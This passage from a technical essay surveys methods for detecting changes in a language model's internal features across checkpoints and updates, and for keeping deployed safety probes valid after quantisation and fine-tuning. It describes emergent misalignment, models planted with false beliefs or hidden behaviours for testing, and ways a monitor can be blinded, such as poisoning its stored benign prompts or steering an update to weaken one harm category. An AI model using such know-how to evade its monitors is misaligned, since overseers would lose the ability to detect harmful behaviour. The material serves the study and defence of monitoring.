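The z-scores remove any movement that all words share, so the test looks for words that changed more than others. The kind of change it finds depends on the series. When Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to word frequencies, it flagged *her*, which became much more common around the 1960s without changing its meaning. Similarly, a series of a feature's average activations can reveal a change in how strongly the feature activates, but not in what triggers it.

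The test needs a long series of checkpoints. With six checkpoints and a change in the middle, there are only 20 ways to choose which three come first, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05. With 21 checkpoints, there are 352,716 ways to choose the first ten, which is just enough for one feature out of 16,384 to remain significant after the correction. The test is still weakest for the most recent changes, because a change just before the last two checkpoints can't give a p-value below 1/210.

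Choosing the date with the lowest p-value also exaggerates the evidence, because a low p-value is more likely to occur by chance when up to 20 dates are tested. Repeating the search in every shuffled series and comparing the real series' lowest p-value with theirs corrects for this.

A more serious problem is that successive checkpoints are not independent. Kulkarni and colleagues trained each period's embedding separately from random starting values, but each checkpoint of a model continues from the one before. If a feature's z-score rises steadily from the first checkpoint to the last, no shuffled order can produce a larger difference between the later and earlier averages. The p-value is then as low as possible at every checkpoint, and the test would report a change point where none exists. Even a feature that drifts at random can produce a low p-value, because its position at one checkpoint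 is close to its position at the next.

A second training run with a different seed provides a better comparison than shuffled checkpoints, because its features also drift gradually. If a feature jumps at step 3,000 in both runs, the data or the learning-rate schedule at that point probably caused it. If it jumps in one run but drifts slowly in the other, the timing of the jump may be due to chance.

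## Testing the detector on changes planted on purpose

Noise floors and corrections for multiple tests limit a detector's false alarms, but they don't measure how many real changes it misses. Measuring its *sensitivity*, the share of real changes it finds, requires cases where the changes are already known. Linguists have obtained such cases by altering texts and by paying people to compare old and new uses of a word. Language model researchers mostly create them by fine-tuning a model to have a known new behaviour.

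### Giving a word a new sense

Dubossarsky and colleagues planted new senses in words to compare Temporal Referencing with methods that train a separate embedding for each period. They took a collection of contemporary American English, shuffled it and divided it into seven artificial periods, so that no word changed meaning between them. They then chose pairs of nouns, a recipient and a donor, and gave the donor's sentences to the recipient in stages, a technique they call *sense injection*:

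1. In the first two periods, the recipient has only its own sentences, and the donor's are missing.
2. In the third period, 25% of the donor's sentences return, with the recipient in place of the donor.
3. Each of the next three periods adds another 25%, until the recipient has as many of the donor's sentences as of its own.
4. The seventh period has the same mixture as the sixth.

If *horde* is the donor and *shoulders* the recipient, "a horde of tourists" becomes "a shoulders of tourists". The two words were unrelated in 160 pairs and related in the other 196, like *maker* and *creator*. The new sense is harder to detect in related pairs because it resembles the old one.

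By the sixth period, the recipient occurred twice as often as at the start, and a change in frequency alone can alter a word's vector. Each recipient therefore had a control word that also doubled in frequency, by gaining more of its own sentences without gaining a new sense.

For each word, the researchers measured the six cosine distances between successive periods. They classified a word as changed if the largest distance fell at one of the four steps that added donor sentences, and as stable if it fell at the first or last step. Picking a step at random would therefore correctly classify 67% of the changed words and 33% of the control words.

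| Method | Unrelated sense | Related sense | Control words | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS with Procrustes | 86% | 78% | 37% | 59% |
| SGNS with Temporal Referencing | 91% | 78% | 57% | 70% |
| Word counts (PPMI), separate periods | 83% | 73% | 52% | 65% |
| Word counts (PPMI) with Temporal Referencing | 83% | 73% | 54% | 66% |
| Guessing | 67% | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Procrustes ranked second on the changed words but last overall, because it was hardly better than guessing on the control words. A detector's sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret without its accuracy on controls.

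The doses were also less even than they look, because the donor's sentences were added to the recipient's own. The new sense makes up about 20%, 33%, 43% and 50% of the recipient's uses at the four steps. The first step is the largest, and the average distance peaked there for all four methods. A word counted as detected no matter which of the four steps had the peak. The scores therefore don't show how small a change each method can find. Measuring that would require smaller doses and a separate score for each dose.

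### Words judged by people

Real changes are messier than planted ones, and the standard test for them is still *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition that provided texts from two periods in English, German, Swedish and Latin, with 31 to 48 test words per language. For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm grouped the uses into senses, and the researchers counted each sense in each period. In their example, *cell* meant a chamber in 12 early uses and a phone in none, while in the later sample it meant a chamber in 4 uses and a phone in 18.

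Without seeing the labels, the 33 teams had to decide which words had gained or lost a sense and rank the words by how much the proportions of their senses had changed. The stable words matched the changed ones in part of speech and frequency trend.

The best team classified 68.7% of words correctly, averaged over the languages, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". In the ranking task, the best average Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.527, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The systems' ranks on the two tasks correlated only weakly (0.22). The leading systems used static embeddings, which have one vector per word and period, rather than a vector for each occurrence. Some systems' scores correlated with word frequency at above 0.8, even with matched frequencies.

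Scores in the ranking task have since risen a lot, except in Latin. Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, tested XL-LEXEME, a model trained on labelled examples to recognise whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They scored each word by the average distance between its early and late occurrences:

| | English | German | Swedish | Latin |
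|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the ranking task, 2020 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| XL-LEXEME, 2024 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The comparison somewhat favours the newer model. The competition allowed no training on labelled data, and Periti and Tahmasebi used only the sentences that annotators had judged, not the full collections. The Latin labels are also less reliable, since only one annotator judged each word.

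XL-LEXEME was still the strongest encoder in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, February 2026). Goworek and Dubossarsky paired each early occurrence of a word with a similar late one and averaged the distances within pairs. With this score, on vectors reduced to their main dimensions, XL-LEXEME's correlation averaged 0.694 over seven languages, compared with 0.635 for the usual average over all pairs. Averaging over all pairs can hide a new sense that appears in only a few uses, and it could also hide a rare new trigger for a feature.

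The test is too small to distinguish good systems from slightly better ones. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that with 37 English words, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and a measured correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from 0.21 to 0.71. They also question some of the labels. The German word *Seminar* is labeled stable, but they found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course.

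A detector that scores well on selected words may still do poorly when searching a whole vocabulary. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite work in which many of the highest-scoring words in such a search reflected a change of topic rather than a change of meaning. A researcher who plans to scan all 16,384 units of an SAE should therefore test the detector on all of them, not just on a few candidates.

### A planted change in a model

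A fine-tune can serve the same purpose as sense injection, but its effect is less certain. Adding donor sentences to a word changes its use by construction, while a model may not learn from examples added to its training set. Even if it does, it might reuse an old feature, form a new one or change only its later layers. The researcher knows what the training data contained and can test the model's behavior, but doesn't know in advance which feature should have changed.

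One possible design uses a feature that is active when a model recommends seeing a doctor. The planted change is a new trigger for it: questions about repairing bicycles. Each training set has 3,000 examples, and the dose *k* is the number of bicycle answers that recommend a doctor:

| Training examples | Planted version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle question, answer recommends a doctor | *k* | 0 |
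| Bicycle question, ordinary answer | 1,000 − *k* | 1,000 |
| Medical question, answer recommends a doctor | 1,000 | 1,000 + *k* |
| Medical question, ordinary answer | 1,000 | 1,000 − *k* |

Both versions contain the same number of bicycle questions, medical questions and recommendations, but only the planted version combines bicycles with doctors. The control adds more examples of the old association, just as the control words gained more of their own sentences. A detector that reacts to any strengthening of the feature will therefore raise false alarms on the control.

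Suitable doses are 10, 50, 250 and 1,000. Repeating the experiment with five associations and four seeds each gives 20 planted runs and 20 controls per dose, or 160 small fine-tunes in all. Using 20 seeds of the bicycle example would take as much compute but measure sensitivity to only one change.

The researcher sets the detector's threshold beforehand using repeated harmless fine-tunes, and whoever runs the detector doesn't know which models are controls. A planted run counts as detected if the detector flags a unit that fires more on new bicycle questions than it did before the update, and if ablating that unit makes the model recommend a doctor less often on those questions. The researcher also tests the model's answers to see whether it learned the association. If the model didn't learn it, the researcher reports the run separately, because there may have been nothing to detect.

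Suppose the detector finds the change in 2, 7, 16 and 20 of the 20 runs at each dose, in order of increasing dose, and reports a new trigger in 4 of the 80 controls. At a dose of 250 examples, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. In practice the interval is wider, because runs with the same association resemble one another. If this detector finds nothing after a real update, the update could still contain a new association as strong as one learned from 50 examples, because the detector usually misses associations of that strength.

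### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind for crosscoders. A standard crosscoder tends to miss the effects of a narrow fine-tune because they appear in few activations, and usually only slightly. A unit that represents the change therefore reduces the reconstruction error very little, so training assigns the limited number of units to common shared features instead.

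Delta-Crosscoder makes three changes to the training:

- It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leaves the other 80% for differences between the models.
- It adds a *delta loss*, ‖Δ − (W_tuned − W_base)z‖², where Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, each W is a model's decoder, and z contains only the units outside the shared part. These units must therefore predict the difference without help from the shared ones.
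- Part of the training text consists of general prompts, half with answers by the original model and half with answers by the fine-tuned one. Both models read all of it.

Each of the ten test models had a known change. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hid the word *gold* while giving hints about it, and one had gained a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

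For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three units outside the shared part that were most specific to the fine-tuned version, steered the model with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a success if at least one unit was causally related to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder that only reserves shared units succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active units and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both figures). The BatchTopK crosscoder had worked well when Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version, which is a much bigger change.

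When Kassem and colleagues added the cake unit's direction to the original model, it generated text endorsing the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The unit for cats was a less clear success, because steering with it made the original model generate more text about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, even if the models are treated as independent cases, and six of them share one kind of alteration. Each model was also altered at only one strength, which was high for the false facts, planted using 40,000 synthetic documents. The result therefore doesn't show how weak a change the method can detect.

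Kassem and colleagues report "0% method-level false positives", but they count a false positive when a method finds no causally relevant unit in an altered model, which most researchers would call a miss. The 0% therefore means that the method found a causally relevant unit in all ten altered models. It doesn't measure how many flagged units are wrong. They also report that in most models only the top-ranked unit caused the behaviour, while the other candidates had no systematic effect. If one candidate in three is right, the false discovery rate among candidates is 67%. That rate may be acceptable when somebody tests every candidate by steering, but not when the list of flagged units is the final result.

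Their null test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms outside the shared part were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so no unit looked exclusive to either copy. This shows that the method doesn't find false differences between identical models. A harmless fine-tune of equal size would have been a harder test, because for identical models Δ is zero on every text and the delta loss itself pushes the two decoders together.

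### Monitoring for emergent misalignment

A detector can be much simpler if its builders know what kind of change they fear. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed seven directions through training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They worked in four steps:

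1. For each trait, give the original model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction.
2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the last token.
3. Measure how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since the start.
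4. Use a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate from these seven numbers how often the model gives misaligned answers. Flag the checkpoint if the estimate exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tunes on four datasets. They then tested the predictors on fine-tunes on three other datasets, where GPT-4o judged the models' answers to determine which checkpoints were misaligned. The predictors classified 98.1% of the 468 checkpoints correctly. They missed 4 of the 217 misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Those 5 all came from runs that later became misaligned.

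Planted changes need a behavioural check because they may not take effect. One test dataset contained number sequences that earlier researchers had designed to cause emergent misalignment, but they did not cause it in these models. Without the test of the models' answers, the absence of alerts from the monitor on those runs would have counted as misses.

Nghiem and colleagues trained a 256-unit SAE on each original model and gave the changes in its average activations to the same kinds of predictor. These monitors missed 32% to 42% of the dangerous checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. The two nonlinear versions had AUCs of 0.963 and 0.975, close to the trait monitor's 0.989, so they ranked the checkpoints well and missed dangerous ones mostly because their estimates fell below the 6% threshold. An SAE with 256 units is also very small, and the trait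 monitor used directions chosen for this problem. When the researchers replaced its seven traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the random forest missed 37%.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control, fine-tuning each model on questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless answers to the same questions. The models gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time after the dangerous training and less than 0.5% of the time after the harmless training. Yet in Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far along the seven directions as the dangerous training did, so a detector based only on the size of the drift could easily confuse the two. The trait monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

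These rates apply only to changes similar to those in the training data. When the researchers removed the three datasets of harmful advice from an enlarged training set, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports data, which left few clearly misaligned examples for most of the models, it missed 68%. The monitor also can't identify a change of meaning, because it measures only how strongly the model's average activation points in seven fixed directions.

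### Comparing what the models write

If a change matters because it alters behaviour, comparing the two models' answers may be simpler. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between pairs of models given the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped these descriptions and summarised each group. In the other, the researchers ran all the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for units that fired more often on one model's answers.

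The SAE method and the language-model method performed about equally well at predicting differences in new answers. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both detected that the model gave harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that its average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The language-model method also gave more general descriptions. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the SAE method reported pipe and hyphen characters.

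This is evidence against using an SAE to read answers, but not against tracking internal features, because both methods worked only from the text, not from the activations of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues also included a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. Neither method discovered the assumption, because the model never expressed it in its answers to these prompts. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

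When a behaviour does show in the answers, the main advantage of internal monitoring may be that each check takes less work. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised its first alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4, so it gave little advance warning. But each check needs only 115 prompts, with no answers to generate or judge. This saving comes only after the predictor has been trained, which requires many fine-tunes with judged answers.

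Internal methods may also depend less on choosing the right prompts. If one everyday prompt in 1,000 concerns bicycles, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and comparing answers would then miss the planted link between bicycles and doctors. Adding bicycle questions would help only someone who already suspected bicycles. Kassem and colleagues retrained Delta-Crosscoder without the fine-tuning data for two kinds of alteration, and it still recovered the relevant units. Comparing outputs on the same altered models, with the same doses and prompts, would show how often this advantage matters.

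## Keeping a deployed monitor valid after an update

A team with a deployed probe has a narrower task than a researcher searching thousands of features for change, because the team already knows which feature matters. After each update, it has to decide whether to keep, adjust or replace the probe. Benchmarks from 2026 give a fair idea of which updates cause problems for probes and which repairs work.

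### Which updates break a probe

The personal-data probe was one of four kinds that Duan tested. The second kind detected harmful prompts, the third detected high-stakes situations in synthetic texts, and the fourth distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan calls the fourth kind a refusal probe, although its labels describe the prompt, not the model's response. Duan trained every kind at six layers of each model, on five subsamples of the data, and tested the frozen probes after each of twelve updates. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and subsample, or *cells*.

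| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
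| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantised model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is clear, but the number of cells overstates the evidence. Merging a LoRA correction into the weights hardly changes what the model computes, so the two LoRA rows largely count the same failures twice. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four training recipes on two models, and the layers and subsamples share the same fine-tuned models. Duan did, however, repeat the safety fine-tune with three seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

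Personal-data probes lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cells, harmfulness probes in 36%, high-stakes probes in 21% and refusal probes in 8%. These rates include quantisation, which caused only 16 of the 768 losses of this size. After fine-tuning alone, the rate for personal-data probes was at least 82%.

Part of the spread between probes comes from the AUC scale. If each class's scores are normally distributed, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 removes about a third of the separation between the two classes, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 removes about a fifth. The personal-data probes started near 0.85 and the refusal probes near 0.99, so a smaller proportional loss of separation would produce the same AUC drop in the personal-data probes. The ordering still holds after correcting for this, with median losses corresponding to roughly 31% of the separation for personal data and 8% for refusal.

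However, refusal probes don't always remain reliable after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a similar test, with the same prompts, on two Qwen models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The AUC of ordinary probes fell by an average of between 0.048 and 0.098.

Duan also trained a predictor to rank probes by their expected loss, using only information available before testing the updated model. It clearly beat simple lookup tables on a new type of update but not on a new model, which is unsurprising with only two models. A team could use such a ranking to decide which probes to test first, but not which ones to leave untested.

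### What a successful repair shows

Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 had probes that had not degraded enough to need repair. For the other 111, Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This *label-free realignment* repaired all 111, where repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUC or bringing the AUC back above 0.70. Most results were much better than that standard. The personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

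Like the recovery of the retrained probes, this is good evidence that fine-tuning had re-encoded the concepts rather than removed them. A linear map can't add information that its input lacks, and Duan fitted this one without knowing which texts contained personal data.

A restored AUC doesn't show that the feature's meaning is unchanged, because it depends only on the old labelled texts. If the probe has started to respond to order numbers but the test set has none, the AUC will be the same as before. A retrained probe could also reach the old AUC by relying on a different feature that fits the same labels, such as one for long strings of digits.

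New triggers of this kind are a realistic worry. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions. SAEs trained on the base models still reconstructed the chat models' activations well, but individual features fired in different contexts or with different intensities. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features.

AUC also doesn't measure how a feature affects the model's behavior. A model may still represent a request as harmful without acting on that information. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study of compressed models in which a harm probe kept its AUC, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

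### When only the threshold fails

AUC also ignores the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. With benign scores on a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by 1.3 standard deviations, the rate becomes about 15%, close to the worst case that Shire and Kim measured.

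The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. Most of the increases occurred when a base model was replaced with its chat version, but they also changed the prompt format in those comparisons, so they can't tell whether the kind of update was responsible. The rate fell by more than half in one comparison, an update of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. This kind of failure is more dangerous because the monitor misses more harmful prompts. It caught 36.5% of them after the update, down from 73.8%, although its AUC fell by only 0.004.

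The mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explained most of these changes. Across 63 cells with preregistered predictions, these two quantities accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cells. They did so in 77% of the 22 cells where the rate had moved substantially.

A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught only 2% of the layers where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A second check, which needs no new labels, runs stored benign prompts through the updated model and counts the alarms. It caught 94% of those layers but also flagged 11% of the undamaged ones.

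The repair is to move the threshold to the score that 1% of the stored benign prompts now exceed. In all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. The detection rate doesn't necessarily recover. In the comparison with the largest loss, the monitor caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after it with the new threshold.

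The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Shire and Kim replaced ten benign prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. Their scores became the ten highest and raised the threshold so much that the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Distilled and post-trained models

Some probes still work after much heavier training than Duan's fine-tunes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a *distilled* reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger model R1.

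The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos had used for training, the probes' AUC on prompt types held out of training changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and on prompts from other sources it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. The rotation also wasn't specific to the safety direction, since 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

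A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, which may explain why such large rotations did so little harm. If the whole rotation had reduced the separation between the classes, the probe would have kept a fraction cos θ of that separation, or 82% to 86% in the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score.

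Tsatsos's results look better than Duan's partly because the two studies chose layers differently. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the base model, while Duan's totals include six fixed layers. Shire and Kim also found larger losses at other layers, up to 0.106, compared with 0.006 at the best layer. The choice of concepts also matters, since Tsatsos tested neither personal data nor high-stakes situations.

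A probe can survive an update and still be a poor monitor. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos's probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, far above the 0.728 of a classifier that used only the text. On the outside prompts, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38% to 68% after distillation. The probes seem to respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful, and this flaw carries over when they are reused on the successor.

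Two anonymous submissions from October 2026, which Shire and Kim summarise, followed probes through the stages of post-training. *Fighting the Drift* studied supervised, preference and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and found that most of the gap between old and retrained probes appeared after the supervised stage. Label-free realignment closed much of that gap but sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged, so Duan's 111 out of 111 shouldn't be taken as typical. *The Base Case* studied OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and found that rankings survived but thresholds drifted. Updating a model that had already been through post-training moved the threshold less than updating a base model did.

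### Scores relative to fixed examples

A monitor can also avoid the model's own coordinates by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed list of reference texts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos join a text's activations from many layers into one long vector g(x) and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each reference text rᵢ:

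angle(x, rᵢ) = arccos[g(x)·g(rᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(rᵢ)‖)].

With 300 reference texts, every model produces 300 numbers, whatever its size, and the same probe can read them.

Their main experiments moved probes between independently trained models. For detecting unsafe answers to one set of prompts, a relative probe had an AUC of 0.949 on the model it was trained on and 0.864 on a different one. Other transfers failed. A transferred probe for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to chance. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present in the model.

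The results were better when the new model was an update of the old one. These are the average losses of AUC after the refusal fine-tunes:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Relative, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Relative, six layers combined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The gain in the last row may have little to do with relative coordinates. A rotation leaves angles unchanged only if the activations for the text and the reference texts rotate together, but these probes used reference activations saved from the old model. If rotation was the problem, recomputing them with the updated model should have helped, but for the six-layer probes it made little difference in most settings and clearly hurt in others. On the larger model, a relative probe on one layer did worse than an ordinary probe. Combining six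 layers may therefore account for much of the improvement, and an ordinary probe trained on all six would be a fairer comparison.

There are other ways to transfer a probe between models. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, which makes it independent of rotations and other linear changes of the activation space. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that a learned map between the activations of small and large models can transfer probes between them with little loss.

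### Limiting drift during fine-tuning

A developer who controls the training can try to keep features from changing. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, pass activations through a frozen SAE during fine-tuning and measure how far, on average, each unit's activation moves from a reference value. They add a penalty when a protected unit moves more than a set amount. They add a second penalty when units that the new task needs move too little, since the model could otherwise avoid the first penalty by learning nothing. One version measures the movement on 200 stored texts from each earlier task, and another stores no texts.

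Ning and colleagues designed the method to stop models forgetting earlier tasks, and it did this well on two benchmarks. It might also keep a frozen probe accurate for longer, though lower average drift doesn't guarantee that any particular direction won't change. Adding the monitored feature to the penalty is riskier, because training could then keep the probe's score steady while the behaviour changes elsewhere in the model, and the probe would no longer be an independent check.

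### What to save before an update

Several of these checks compare the two versions on the same texts, so the team has to collect the material while it still has the old checkpoint:

- **The complete monitor.** This includes the probe's weights, layer, token position, scaling and threshold, and the exact prompt format. A new chat template can shift the scores even if the weights hardly change.
- **Benign prompts from real use.** At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 will give anywhere from 4 to 17 false alarms by chance, and a sample of 5,000 about 37 to 64. The larger sample is worth the small extra cost.
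- **Labelled examples.** These should cover every category that the monitor is meant to catch, along with harmless texts that look similar. Shire and Kim found that an attacker who controlled the update could sometimes weaken detection of one harm category without triggering the overall checks. Labelled examples of that category, kept secret from the attacker, exposed it.
- **Activations for fitting a map.** About 10,000 unlabelled texts on subjects unrelated to the update should be enough. One vector of 3,584 numbers for each, at two bytes per number, takes up about 72 MB.
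- **The noise floor.** The team needs to know how much AUC, detection and the false-alarm rate move after harmless fine-tunes of similar size.
- **The feature's effect.** If the monitor is supposed to predict behaviour, the team should record how ablating the direction changes the old model's answers.

### What to run afterwards

The checks run from cheap to expensive:

1. Run the benign prompts through the updated model and count the alarms at the old threshold.
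2. Run the labelled examples and calculate AUC and detection, separately for each category.
3. If AUC has fallen, fit a rotation from the new activations to the old ones on the unrelated texts, and test the old probe again.
4. If that isn't enough, train a new probe on the updated activations and test it on examples left out of the training.
5. Whatever the earlier results, label a fresh sample of recent texts, including answers written by the updated model. Some should come from above the threshold and some from below it.

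| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| AUC, detection and false alarms are within the noise floor, and the fresh labels agree with the scores | No action |
| AUC is stable, but the false-alarm rate or detection has moved | Recalibrate: reset the threshold |
| AUC has fallen, and the rotation restores it | Realign, then reset the threshold |
| The rotation doesn't restore AUC, but a new probe does | Retrain, then set a new threshold |
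| A new probe also fails, the fresh labels reveal new triggers, or the feature's effect has changed | Interpret the feature again |

The monitor's threshold has to be reset after realignment, because realignment restores the ranking better than the error rates. Shire and Kim fitted rotations in three groups of nine updates each. After realignment, the false-alarm rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6, 4 and 3 updates, respectively. With a more flexible linear map, it was off by that much in all 27.

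### Can realignment hide a real change?

A map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones could remove the change the team needs to detect. Fitting the map on texts unrelated to the update reduces this risk.

The unrelated texts used to fit the map still have to vary along the direction that the probe reads. For a personal-data probe, texts that contain nothing resembling personal data barely constrain the map in that direction, so the repair may fail. If the old probe's scores vary far less on the fitting texts than on the labelled examples, the team needs more varied texts.

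Restricting the map to a rotation also helps, since a rotation can't undo a change in strength. Shire and Kim note that Duan doesn't say how the map in the repair experiment was fitted. If it was a general linear map, some of the 111 repairs may have undone real changes in strength.

Fitting a second rotation on texts about the update's subject can show whether the change is specific to that subject. If this rotation restores the AUC and the one fitted on unrelated texts doesn't, the update has changed the model's representations differently for that subject than for others, and somebody should investigate before putting the repaired monitor back into use.

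Neither precaution can detect a new trigger that is missing from the old labels. Only newly labelled examples can do that.

### A worked case

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a probe to detect personal data in messages to its customer-service model. It then fine-tunes the model on letters from medical clinics. Four harmless fine-tunes had changed the AUC by at most 0.01 and left the false-alarm rate between 0.8% and 1.4%. The team runs the checks on 5,000 benign messages and 1,000 messages with personal data:

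| Monitor | AUC | False alarms | Personal data caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% |
| After the update, unchanged | 0.86 | 6.2% | 50% |
| Threshold reset only | 0.86 | 1.0% | 21% |
| Realigned, old threshold | 0.94 | 1.8% | 54% |
| Realigned, threshold reset | 0.94 | 1.0% | 45% |

After the update, the monitor still catches half the messages with personal data but raises six times as many false alarms, so checking only the detection rate would miss the problem. Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms but loses more than half the detections, because the ranking has got worse. The rotation, fitted on recipes, news and product reviews, brings the AUC back to within the noise floor of its original value. A retrained probe reaches an AUC of 0.945, too small an improvement to justify replacing the old one.

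The team then labels 200 recent messages that the realigned monitor flagged. Fifty contain no personal data by the company's definition, and 40 of those include an appointment code. The old test set has no appointment codes, so the AUC of 0.94 could not have reflected these errors.

These 40 messages are a biased sample because the team found them among the alarms. The team therefore writes 100 new harmless messages with appointment codes and runs them through both versions. The old model and probe flag 2, and the updated model with the realigned probe flags 58. To check whether the map is causing the extra flags, the team also runs the old probe on the updated model without the map, using a threshold reset to 1%. The old probe flags 55, so the new trigger comes from the update.

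The next step depends on whether an appointment code counts as personal data. If it doesn't, the team should retrain the probe with messages containing these codes labelled as harmless. If it does, because a clinic could use the code to identify a patient, the probe has become more useful. The team should then change its definition of personal data, relabel the test set and use messages without codes to set a new threshold.
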